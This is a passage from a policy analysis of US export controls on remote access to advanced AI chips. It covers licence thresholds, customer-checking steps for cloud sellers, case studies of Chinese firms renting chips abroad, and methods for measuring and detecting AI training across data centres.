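The rule may not cover computing rented from data centres in the United States. National Law Review reasons that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, and have not been transferred in-country either, because the regulations define such a transfer as one within a foreign country. The provision on customer checks also refers to a "foreign data center". On this reading, a neocloud in Texas could rent 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, to a company in Shanghai without a licence under § 744.24. The 2024 proposal would at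 least have required the neocloud to identify that customer.

This may be less perverse than it looks, because American authorities can more easily force a seller in Texas than one in Malaysia to end a rental. But they cannot order a seller to end a rental they don't know about, and the remote access rule creates no record of it.

The table applies both controls to these cases. In each, the customer is a single company with its headquarters in China.

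| Seller and rental | TPP for the customer | New control, § 744.24 | Older control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre with 2,048 H100s, rents out 757 | 11,984,824 | Below the threshold | No, 37% of compute |
| The same data centre, rents out 758 | 12,000,656 | Licence needed | No, 37% of compute |
| Foreign data centre with 1,000 H100s, rents out 600 | 9,499,200 | Below the threshold | Licence needed, 60% of compute |
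| Two unlinked foreign data centres with 2,048 H100s, 700 rented from each | 11,082,400 at each | Below the threshold at each | No, 34% of compute at each |
| Data centre in Texas, rents out 10,000 H100s | 158,320,000 | Probably outside the rule | Probably outside, since it also depends on an export |

### The five-country licence

The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil more strictly. Sending advanced AI chips to any of these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence regardless of intended use or quantity. BIS considers the risk of chips reaching prohibited users unusually high there. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved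 companies.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A small American neocloud can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian neocloud needs one for every order. Both are still subject to § 744.24 if they serve Chinese customers.

The exemption helps BIS, because an American parent company is easier to question and punish. It also puts local sellers at a disadvantage, however well they check their customers. A Malaysian neocloud with excellent records and no Chinese clients still has to apply and wait.

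### First effects

Suppliers began imposing their own conditions before the rule took effect. Tom's Hardware reported that in early November Nvidia told data-centre operators to limit Chinese remote access so that at least 51 percent of their business came from non-Chinese companies. That resembles the test BIS now reads into the 2023 control, although BIS counts compute and Nvidia might have meant revenue by "business".

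An operator could comply with Nvidia's limit and still break the new control. With 100,000 H100s, it could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, about 65 times the number that triggers § 744.24. This may partly explain why, as Stan reported, some chip sellers refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. A total ban is stricter than the rule requires, but a supplier can check compliance without asking how many chips each customer uses. Small neoclouds have little bargaining power to resist such a term, and losing their Chinese customers could leave many of their machines idle.

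Analysts interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) expect the rule to raise costs in China and bring more business to Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, thinks it will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market". Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University notes that China's five-year plan already favours domestic technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant in Washington, says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and domestic factories cannot meet demand, though he thinks that could begin to change in 2027.

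Until then, Chinese companies have a reason to look for whatever foreign computing they can still rent. Sellers below the threshold are one source, and small neoclouds could get more enquiries as larger operators turn Chinese customers away. This is a guess about incentives, and the first weeks of the rule provide little evidence either way. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described the same terms as in November.

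### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS has to detect how a data centre in another country divides its chips among its customers. Shipping records don't show this, and BIS has traditionally stationed few officers abroad. Even the physical location of chips has been hard to control. Tom's Hardware mentions that B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

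The rule also gives BIS a lot of paperwork. The agency must decide licence applications from existing data centres by 17 February, handle individual licences for five more countries, and read monthly reports and recommender notices. If many companies follow its advice and disclose past rentals, it will have to investigate those too. A seller that applies in good time may still miss the deadline because BIS decides late.

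Another difficulty, raised by WilmerHale, is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 may not allow BIS to regulate the service of providing computing power. A successful challenge would do the most damage to the provisions on existing services and later changes of use. The supplier's duty to ask about customers would be easier to defend because it accompanies an ordinary export of goods. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

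BIS has one strong advantage because nearly every neocloud wants more American chips. It can threaten a seller's future supply without winning a case in a foreign court, and it can also put pressure on governments. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new licence requirements or import restrictions. Such threats should work best on a large, well-known neocloud with a long order book. A company that bought 800 second-hand H100s through a dealer and has no plans to buy more might break the rule for years before BIS learned that the company existed.

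## Checking the customer and its owners

A neocloud can tell a chip supplier only what it has found out about its own customers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, is the most detailed official advice on what to find out. It lists eleven warning signs, along with questions to ask and precautions to take. BIS wrote it for companies that sell advanced chips, but most of it also suits companies that rent them out.

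The guidance is advice, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself. It supplements an older, more general know-your-customer guide. Under the remote access rule, a supplier that ships chips without a licence must now tell the buyer to follow that older guide, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Six steps

The table adapts BIS's advice to rentals. Its steps on payment and on review during the contract go beyond the May 2025 guidance, which mostly covers what a supplier should find out before a sale.

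| Step | What the seller asks for | An adequate answer | Signs of a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Registered name, address, website, business licence and a named contact | The company register, website and telephone number all lead to the same working business | A home address or virtual office, almost no presence online, or an address shared with a blacklisted company |
| Beneficial owner | An ownership chart and the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters | Each layer has a register entry, and the chart ends with named people or a listed company | The chart stops at a holding company, or the customer won't say where its parent is |
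| Source of payment | The paying account and, for a large contract, recent accounts or proof of funding | The customer pays from its own account and has a business that could support the bill | An unrelated company pays, or the bill is far too large for the customer |
| Stated use | What the chips will do, for whom and for how long | A description specific enough to compare with later use | "AI research", or work that does not fit the customer's business |
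| Right to resell | Whether anyone else will use the chips | A signed promise not to resell, or the name and parent of each further user | The customer cannot say where its own users have their headquarters |
| Review during the contract | Fresh answers at set intervals and after any change of owner, payer or use | Answers that agree with the bills, logins and network readings | A new payer, a sudden jump in use, or logins from an unexpected country |

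A customer can pass the identity check and still be a front for someone else. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia had the company set up a local shell company with no visible link to its Chinese parent. The shell's registration was presumably genuine, but a seller could have noticed that a new company with no obvious business wanted 2,400 of the most powerful chips on the market. The company was buying chips, but a customer could use the same kind of shell to rent them.

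BIS also suggests checking whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began. This is a poor test for neoclouds, because legitimate new companies were also incorporated after that date. It can also miss an older company that has new owners or has moved into a new business.

Searching a blacklist for the customer's name can miss a blacklisted owner, so the seller also has to check ownership. *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips* reports that SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company that the United States had blocked since 2019, bought hardware through subsidiaries that the restrictions did not cover. A seller that searched for a subsidiary's name would have found nothing. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

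None of the eleven warning signs is about who pays, although BIS's older guide does mention customers who offer cash for expensive goods that a buyer would normally finance. An unusually large deposit raises a similar question. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had agreed to pay about 50 percent upfront to rent Nvidia B300s from a Southeast Asian neocloud. The usual deposit is around 15 percent, so Moonshot would have paid about $75 million upfront instead of $22.5 million. A seller has a financial reason to welcome such a deposit, but whoever checks customers should ask why one is willing to pay it. The report gives no indication that Moonshot was hiding anything. The company badly needed computing power, and it dropped the deal after BIS announced the remote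 access rule.

When a seller asks what a customer will use the chips for, it needs an answer specific enough to check later. "Adapting an open model to insurance claims on 256 chips from March to June" is useful because the seller can compare it with the customer's bill and network traffic. If the customer is running 2,000 chips in September, the seller has reason to ask why. BIS's guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding the facts.

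The question about resale has to cover the company that ultimately benefits from the computing. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes this company from the customer on the contract. BIS recommends asking a cloud company to attest that it isn't providing chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The cloud company should also promise to pass the export rules on to its own customers.

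A case in Australia shows why the resale question matters. NDTV, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for AI servers. In June 2024 his company installed more than 300 of them, with H100 chips, in a data centre in Brisbane. Three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. Neither the tenant nor the investors had an obvious connection with China, so checks on identity, ownership and payment might have found nothing wrong.

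### The 10-megawatt marker

BIS advises suppliers to find out whether a data centre has the power and cooling to run the servers it has ordered. A centre that lacks them may be a false address for chips going elsewhere. BIS also advises suppliers to get a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there, and to confirm it with a site visit or an independent auditor.

Data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers merit extra scrutiny under the guidance, because they could give a customer enough chips to train large models. That threshold was a reasonable starting point in 2025, but it is now much too high to use as a cut-off. Ten megawatts can power roughly 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, which total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the amount that now triggers a licence requirement for restricted customers. A seller that looks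 closely at its customers only above 10 megawatts could therefore break the remote access rule well below that level.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

On 12 November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 GB200 racks of 72 chips each to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Aivres had also found INF Tech as the tenant, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract to use them. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

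A customer check would have worked well here. INF Tech signed in its own name and had its headquarters in Shanghai, so Indosat knew it was dealing with a Chinese company. The founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, which could have misled a seller that looked only at his nationality. He also heads the AI institute at Fudan University, which reportedly had representatives in the negotiations but did not sign the contract. A careful seller would have asked whether the university would also use the chips.

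Both sides of the deal defended it. INF Tech told the *Journal* that it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers faced the same regulation. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, the US blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American exports. But PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on that list since 2023, owned a third of the parent company of Aivres, the server maker.

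The deal did match one of BIS's warning signs, because Indosat could not have affirmed that its users had their headquarters outside China. But a warning sign only means that the supplier should investigate. In May 2025 BIS said that a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers, if the supplier knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. No published account shows that INF Tech's models were for either.

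The same deal would need a licence today. At 36,000 TPP a chip, 2,300 chips come to 82.8 million TPP, about seven times the present threshold. Indosat would also need the separate licence for shipments to Indonesia. Indosat bought the racks with one Chinese user, INF Tech, already signed up. If INF Tech had more than half the data centre's computing power, BIS could now argue, under its new reading of its 2023 control, that the original shipment needed a licence too.

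### Tencent and Datasection

Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, reportedly gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Tokyo company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only the year before. The *Financial Times* and *Barron's* reported the arrangement in December 2025, both citing unnamed people. According to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts for a large part of its 15,000 Blackwell processors, and the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party.

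Benzinga (2025) reports that Tencent was using B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka. Datasection owned the chips and rented out the computing. Datasection was also building a larger cluster in Sydney. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report an order of 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300s for that site, to serve what the company called one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

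The third party appears in Datasection's own accounts. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* identifies it as NauNau Japan, a Tokyo business partner that accounted for ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026, nearly all of the total. Datasection has not named the company behind NauNau, citing confidentiality. When *Barron's* asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, about Tencent, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

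An identity check on NauNau would have found a Japanese company at a Japanese address. A payment check would have been more useful, since a seller should want to know how a little-known partner can pay ¥30.5 billion. Asking about resale would probably have identified the final customer, because Datasection knew enough about that customer to describe it to investors. If Datasection knew the name all along, as it may well have, then its check worked, but neither the public nor, perhaps, the chip supplier could see the result.

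Nobody in these reports claims that the arrangement was illegal in 2025. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) says it did not violate the rules then in force. This is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with the other coverage. Nvidia replied, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, that the rules deliberately allowed approved firms to build and run clouds outside the restricted countries.

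That defence no longer works for a rental of this size. Even a tenth of the 15,000 chips would come to 54 million TPP at the B200's rating. If Tencent is the customer, Datasection needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving it. Confidentiality is also harder to maintain now that chip suppliers must ask who owns a data centre's customers.

### Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia

American authorities suspect that some chips from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, ended up in China, and they have been investigating since 2024. The doubts here are about the seller, whereas with INF Tech and Tencent they were about the customer renting the chips.

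*What is Megaspeed?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) summarises company filings that show how an old registration can hide a new business. Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a Chinese gaming company, and took its current name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, and both firms list the same two people as their only officers. A supplier that checked only the incorporation date would have found a company older than the export controls.

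The filings do not identify who is behind Swiftdata. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* calls Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, the company's controlling shareholder. Both accounts could be true if she controlled Swiftdata through someone else, but the public record does not establish that. To check, a supplier would have needed an ownership chart showing at least one layer above Swiftdata. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025.

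Megaspeed's finances should also have prompted questions. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. It reported spending only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. A company can legitimately acquire billions of dollars' worth of equipment with little cash, for example through supplier credit or advance payments from customers, but either would have left contracts that a supplier could ask to see. Thairath, reporting Bloomberg's findings, says Megaspeed did not explain where the money came from.

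In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. It bought most of them from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Megaspeed had sent the chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that seemed to serve customers in China remotely. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* reports that when the news agency AFP rang the number on the company's website, the person who answered said it was a residential line.

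Three separate claims about Megaspeed often run together in the coverage, and they differ in law.

1. It rented computing to customers in China. As The New York Times notes, this was not necessarily illegal.
2. It was really a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration. If so, its suppliers should have had licences to sell it advanced chips.
3. It sent chips into China without a licence. This would have been illegal, and nobody has proved it.

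The evidence for the third claim is mixed. MEXC cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported more chips than seemed to be running in its known data centres. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) quotes an unnamed Indonesian official who said police had found racks that looked unused, and no GPUs. The official also alleged that most of the hardware had gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China. But months of investigation in Malaysia have not shown that any chips left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

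Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. A full count would help settle the third claim, if outsiders can see the result.

Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site, also in June 2025, The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list, though Nvidia acted only after the department had asked for its records.

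In October 2025, four months after Megaspeed went on the "no sell" list, Nvidia was still publicly denying that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later asked in a television interview whether Nvidia had known its client. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia had recently formed an export control committee.

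A listing of this kind does not mean the company broke the law. BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will be involved in diverting chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS listed six other companies at the same time as Megaspeed, including a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, which also denies diverting chips. No charges against Megaspeed have become public.

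A one-off customer check would probably have turned up enough to delay the first large sale to Megaspeed, but it could not have shown where the chips were a year later. That requires inspecting them in person. Nvidia had asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that the customers still had their machines, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

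### What sellers' standard terms require

An overseer can learn from a seller's published terms what customers have to promise, but the seller may not check those promises. In 2025, the standard terms of AWS, CoreWeave, Lambda, Runpod and Vast.ai differed less than their sign-up processes did, though any of these sellers may have changed its terms since.

The only clause about ownership in AWS's customer agreement required the customer to promise that neither it nor any party that owned or controlled it was under sanctions. This would exclude a blacklisted company that told the truth, but INF Tech could have accepted the clause honestly, because having a headquarters in Shanghai does not put a company under sanctions. AWS handled resale through a separate partner programme, so it had at least a formal way to distinguish a reseller from an ordinary customer.

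The standard terms of the two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Lambda, generally made customers responsible for obeying export law. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, so these terms are a poor guide to the biggest rentals. The two marketplaces, Runpod and Vast.ai, accepted cryptocurrency as well as payment cards. A seller paid in cryptocurrency may lack even the indirect reassurance that a bank has identified the payer, unless the payment company does its own check.

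None of the five normally asked customers to name beneficial owners when they opened an ordinary account, so the ownership of a small account at the hyperscaler was not much better documented than that of one on a marketplace.

### Whether smaller sellers have weaker compliance

Smaller sellers plausibly have fewer people to do these checks, but the evidence is anecdotal. Megaspeed had two listed officers and a nearly empty office while its subsidiary was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. Datasection was new to the business when it signed its largest customer. Neither example shows how many compliance staff an average neocloud employs or how good they are. Both companies also handled very large numbers of chips despite having few staff.

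The amount of work depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that identifying a customer and verifying its details would take 20 minutes. At that rate, a neocloud with 50 corporate customers would need about 17 hours, while a marketplace with 100,000 account holders would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year. Checking a complicated ownership chart would take much longer than 20 minutes, but a neocloud with a few large contracts could still manage it without a big department. A marketplace could hardly check everyone by hand.

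Enforcement actions do not settle the matter either. Singapore has charged five people and six little-known companies over servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware, and 41 of the charges concern the purchase of 917 servers. The charges allege knowing misconduct, whereas a compliance team mainly prevents mistakes and is of limited use if the owners want the sale to go through.

Large companies have also failed to find out who their customers were. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle US sanctions and export-control cases, mainly over software and services that reached prohibited customers in Russia and elsewhere. Many of the sales went through resellers. The Treasury found that Microsoft often lacked complete information about the final customers, and that its screening missed some companies owned by blacklisted parties. These were software sales, not GPU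 rentals, but the weak points were resellers and beneficial owners, which also matter most in the chip cases.

Hyperscalers have also served Chinese customers who wanted restricted chips. Reuters reported in August 2024, from public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an account with access to A100 and H100 chips at AWS, the largest cloud company in the world. The university bought the service through an intermediary. Amazon said it complied with the applicable US laws. Renting the chips in this way was not generally illegal. The sum is far smaller than Tencent's reported contracts, so the case doesn't show that AWS supplied computing on the same scale.

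## Measuring use across several sellers

Even a thorough customer check does not show a seller what the customer rents elsewhere. Suppose a developer rents 7,500 H100s from each of four neoclouds for 100 days. All four may know the developer's name, owners and purpose, but none knows that the rentals together supply enough computing for a training run of 10^26 operations.

### Capacity and total operations

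The law measures computing power either as the capacity a customer holds at one time (TPP) or as the total arithmetic that goes into training a model (FLOP). The two are related in the way a car's top speed is related to the distance it has driven, so converting one into the other requires an assumption about how hard the chips worked and for how long:

FLOP = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

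At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at peak. Chips in a training run never sustain that speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% utilisation, a customer with 12 million TPP gets about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year. The customer would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53.

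The table makes the same assumptions for four sizes of rental.

| H100s rented | TPP | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 12 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 2,048 | 32 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 143 days | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 29,000 | 459 million | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10 days | 101 days |

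A developer that wants to finish a 10^26 run in about 100 days therefore needs around 29,000 H100s, or 38 times the capacity in the remote access rule. Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000 chips for 90 days, nearly twice as many chip-days, because they assumed 34% utilisation and their figures imply a lower peak speed for each chip. These assumptions can determine whether a customer is judged to have enough compute to reach 10^26 operations. A developer that rents 1,000 H100s for a year from each of ten brokers has 68% of the compute needed on their estimate and about 125% on the one used here. Training with 8-bit numbers would again double the number of operations the chips could perform, without changing their TPP.

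The capacity threshold applies as soon as a restricted customer has access to enough chips, whether it trains models, runs finished ones or does neither. The threshold does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips, so a Chinese company that rented 757 H100s abroad for five years could perform 4.7 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the EU figure, and still be below the capacity threshold.

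A FLOP threshold covers long, slow runs but not short bursts. It also counts all training operations equally, although some improve a model more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which greatly outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after a small amount of extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% of the computing used for GPT-4o's main training run. If a developer did the main run with one seller and the reasoning training with another, the second seller's records would show only a small job, even though it produced much of the improvement.

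### What one seller cannot add up

In the example of the four neoclouds, each records about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above 10^25 but only a quarter of the total. A seller could not find the rest by monitoring more carefully, because its bills, network readings and power meters cover only its own machines. It could ask the other sellers, but they are competitors and have probably promised the customer confidentiality. The remote access rule leaves the same gap because it combines capacity only across linked data centres.

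Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and that its volume and timing can suggest whether outside machines are taking part in the same job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a divided training run, but that detection would probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, where they argue that detection is likely to work under realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. A regulator would still need someone to compare the clues from different sellers.

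Heim and colleagues also recommend that sellers record the rate at which a customer uses computing power, as well as the total. If a training run moves from one seller to the next, each seller sees only part of the total but the full rate. A high rate can therefore give a seller reason to ask questions even when the total it has recorded is small. The rate is less informative when several sellers supply the customer at once, because each sees only a share of it.

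Adding up every seller's figures would give an upper limit on the compute a customer used to train any one model, because the customer may also have trained other models, run finished ones or left chips idle. A total of 10^26 operations would be a good reason to ask the customer what it was doing, but it wouldn't prove that the customer trained one model with that much compute.

### Training across separate sites

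The missing total matters more if a developer can train one model on machines in different places. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the connections inside modern data centres at more than 400 gigabits a second. Connections between unrelated sellers' buildings are much slower, so for a long time developers had little choice but to train on a single large cluster.

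Newer methods reduce how often the sites need to communicate. In DiLoCo, published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that the sites training the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

Two results from 2026 go further, according to Rahman. Decoupled DiLoCo, a variant that Google helped develop, lets a run combine different types of chip and continue when some hardware fails. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed the data exchanged between sites by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing and little of it waiting for the network.

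Slow connections are thus becoming less of an obstacle, but dividing a run still wastes computing. Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them usually produces a worse model than training one in a single place. In Rahman's simulations, this drift alone reduces the useful share of the computing to between 15% and 90%, and the loss grows with the number of copies. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much over a connection of 100 megabits a second, similar to home broadband, as it would in one cluster.

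These simulations extrapolate well beyond the experiments they are based on. A model the size of Covenant-72B would have to train on about 23 trillion tokens (fragments of text) to reach 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Rahman thinks his extrapolations understate performance, so the real losses may be smaller. He also cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that a developer could link 23 large data centres for a single run, using 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and 10 gigawatts of power.

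A regulator can no longer assume that a model is trained at a single site. What developers lose by splitting training across sites suggests which records are most worth combining. A developer is still unlikely to train a frontier model on thousands of single servers rented from an hourly marketplace, whereas a few neoclouds with several thousand chips each could plausibly contribute to one. Developers lose almost nothing, however, by running a finished model across many sellers, because each site can answer requests on its own.

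### What an operator can observe

An operator estimates a customer's use starting from the bill, which Heim and colleagues consider very difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify. The operator can narrow the estimate with other measurements, such as power use, which rises when the chips are working, though not in strict proportion to the number of operations.

Some of these readings are unavailable with bare metal or confidential computing, in which the chip keeps code and data in a protected area that the cloud company cannot read. The table shows what an operator would normally have in each case.

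| Reading | Managed service | Bare metal | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours on the bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw, measured outside the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not its content |
| How busy each chip is | Often | Usually only if the customer agrees | Depends on what the chip reveals |
| Code, training data and finished model | Technically possible, but contracts normally forbid it | No | No, unless the customer chooses to prove something about them |

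A regulator could eventually learn more from confidential computing than from ordinary monitoring. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use the protected area to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or did not train on a particular dataset, without showing anyone the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

### Telling training from other work

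The bill does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one. Three studies from 2026 tried to work this out from physical readings taken from the chip, a server's power supply and a building's electricity meter.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including AI training, AI models in use, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a seller that applied it to 1,000 rentals involving no training would wrongly flag about 31 of them.

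Some of the training runs were disguised. The classifier did worse on new disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, with accuracy between 43% and 87%. But when the disguised training was spread over several GPUs, it identified at least 99.6% of the runs. This is reassuring, since any large model needs many chips.

The study is harder to apply to neoclouds than these figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari assume that cloud customers do not control the server's operating system, but customers who rent bare metal do. Those customers could falsify the readings unless the chip had tamper-resistant hardware. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method depends on trustworthy readings, which much of the neocloud market cannot yet guarantee.

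Measuring power with a physical probe avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. He recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. A neocloud could use this method on bare metal without its customer's help, but it would have to fit probes inside its servers, and the method was tested on one chip in a laboratory rather than on a working cluster.

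A meter on the building's electricity supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect training from such a meter's readings. During training, the chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, giving the building's power use a regular rhythm. The rhythm's speed drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the method tracks it. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

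The new method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second. Because a day has 288 five-minute periods, a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day in a building with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This stricter test still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the computing needed by 93%.

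All the power readings in this study came from a simulation, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. There is some real evidence that training uses power differently from other AI work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity free at its peaks, compared with about 21% when the machines were running finished models. But detecting one training run among others is much harder than observing this difference.

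In the simulation, one job also used nine-tenths of the building's computing power. That resembles a data centre leased to a single lab more than a neocloud with dozens of customers, which would need meters on separate groups of servers. Other work with a regular cycle, such as large batches of requests to a finished model, can cause false alarms. A positive result should therefore lead to a question for the customer before anyone reports a violation.

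None of the three methods shows which model a customer is training or whether two sites are training the same one. The distinction between training a model and running it may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as models do more of their computing while in use.

### The privacy objection

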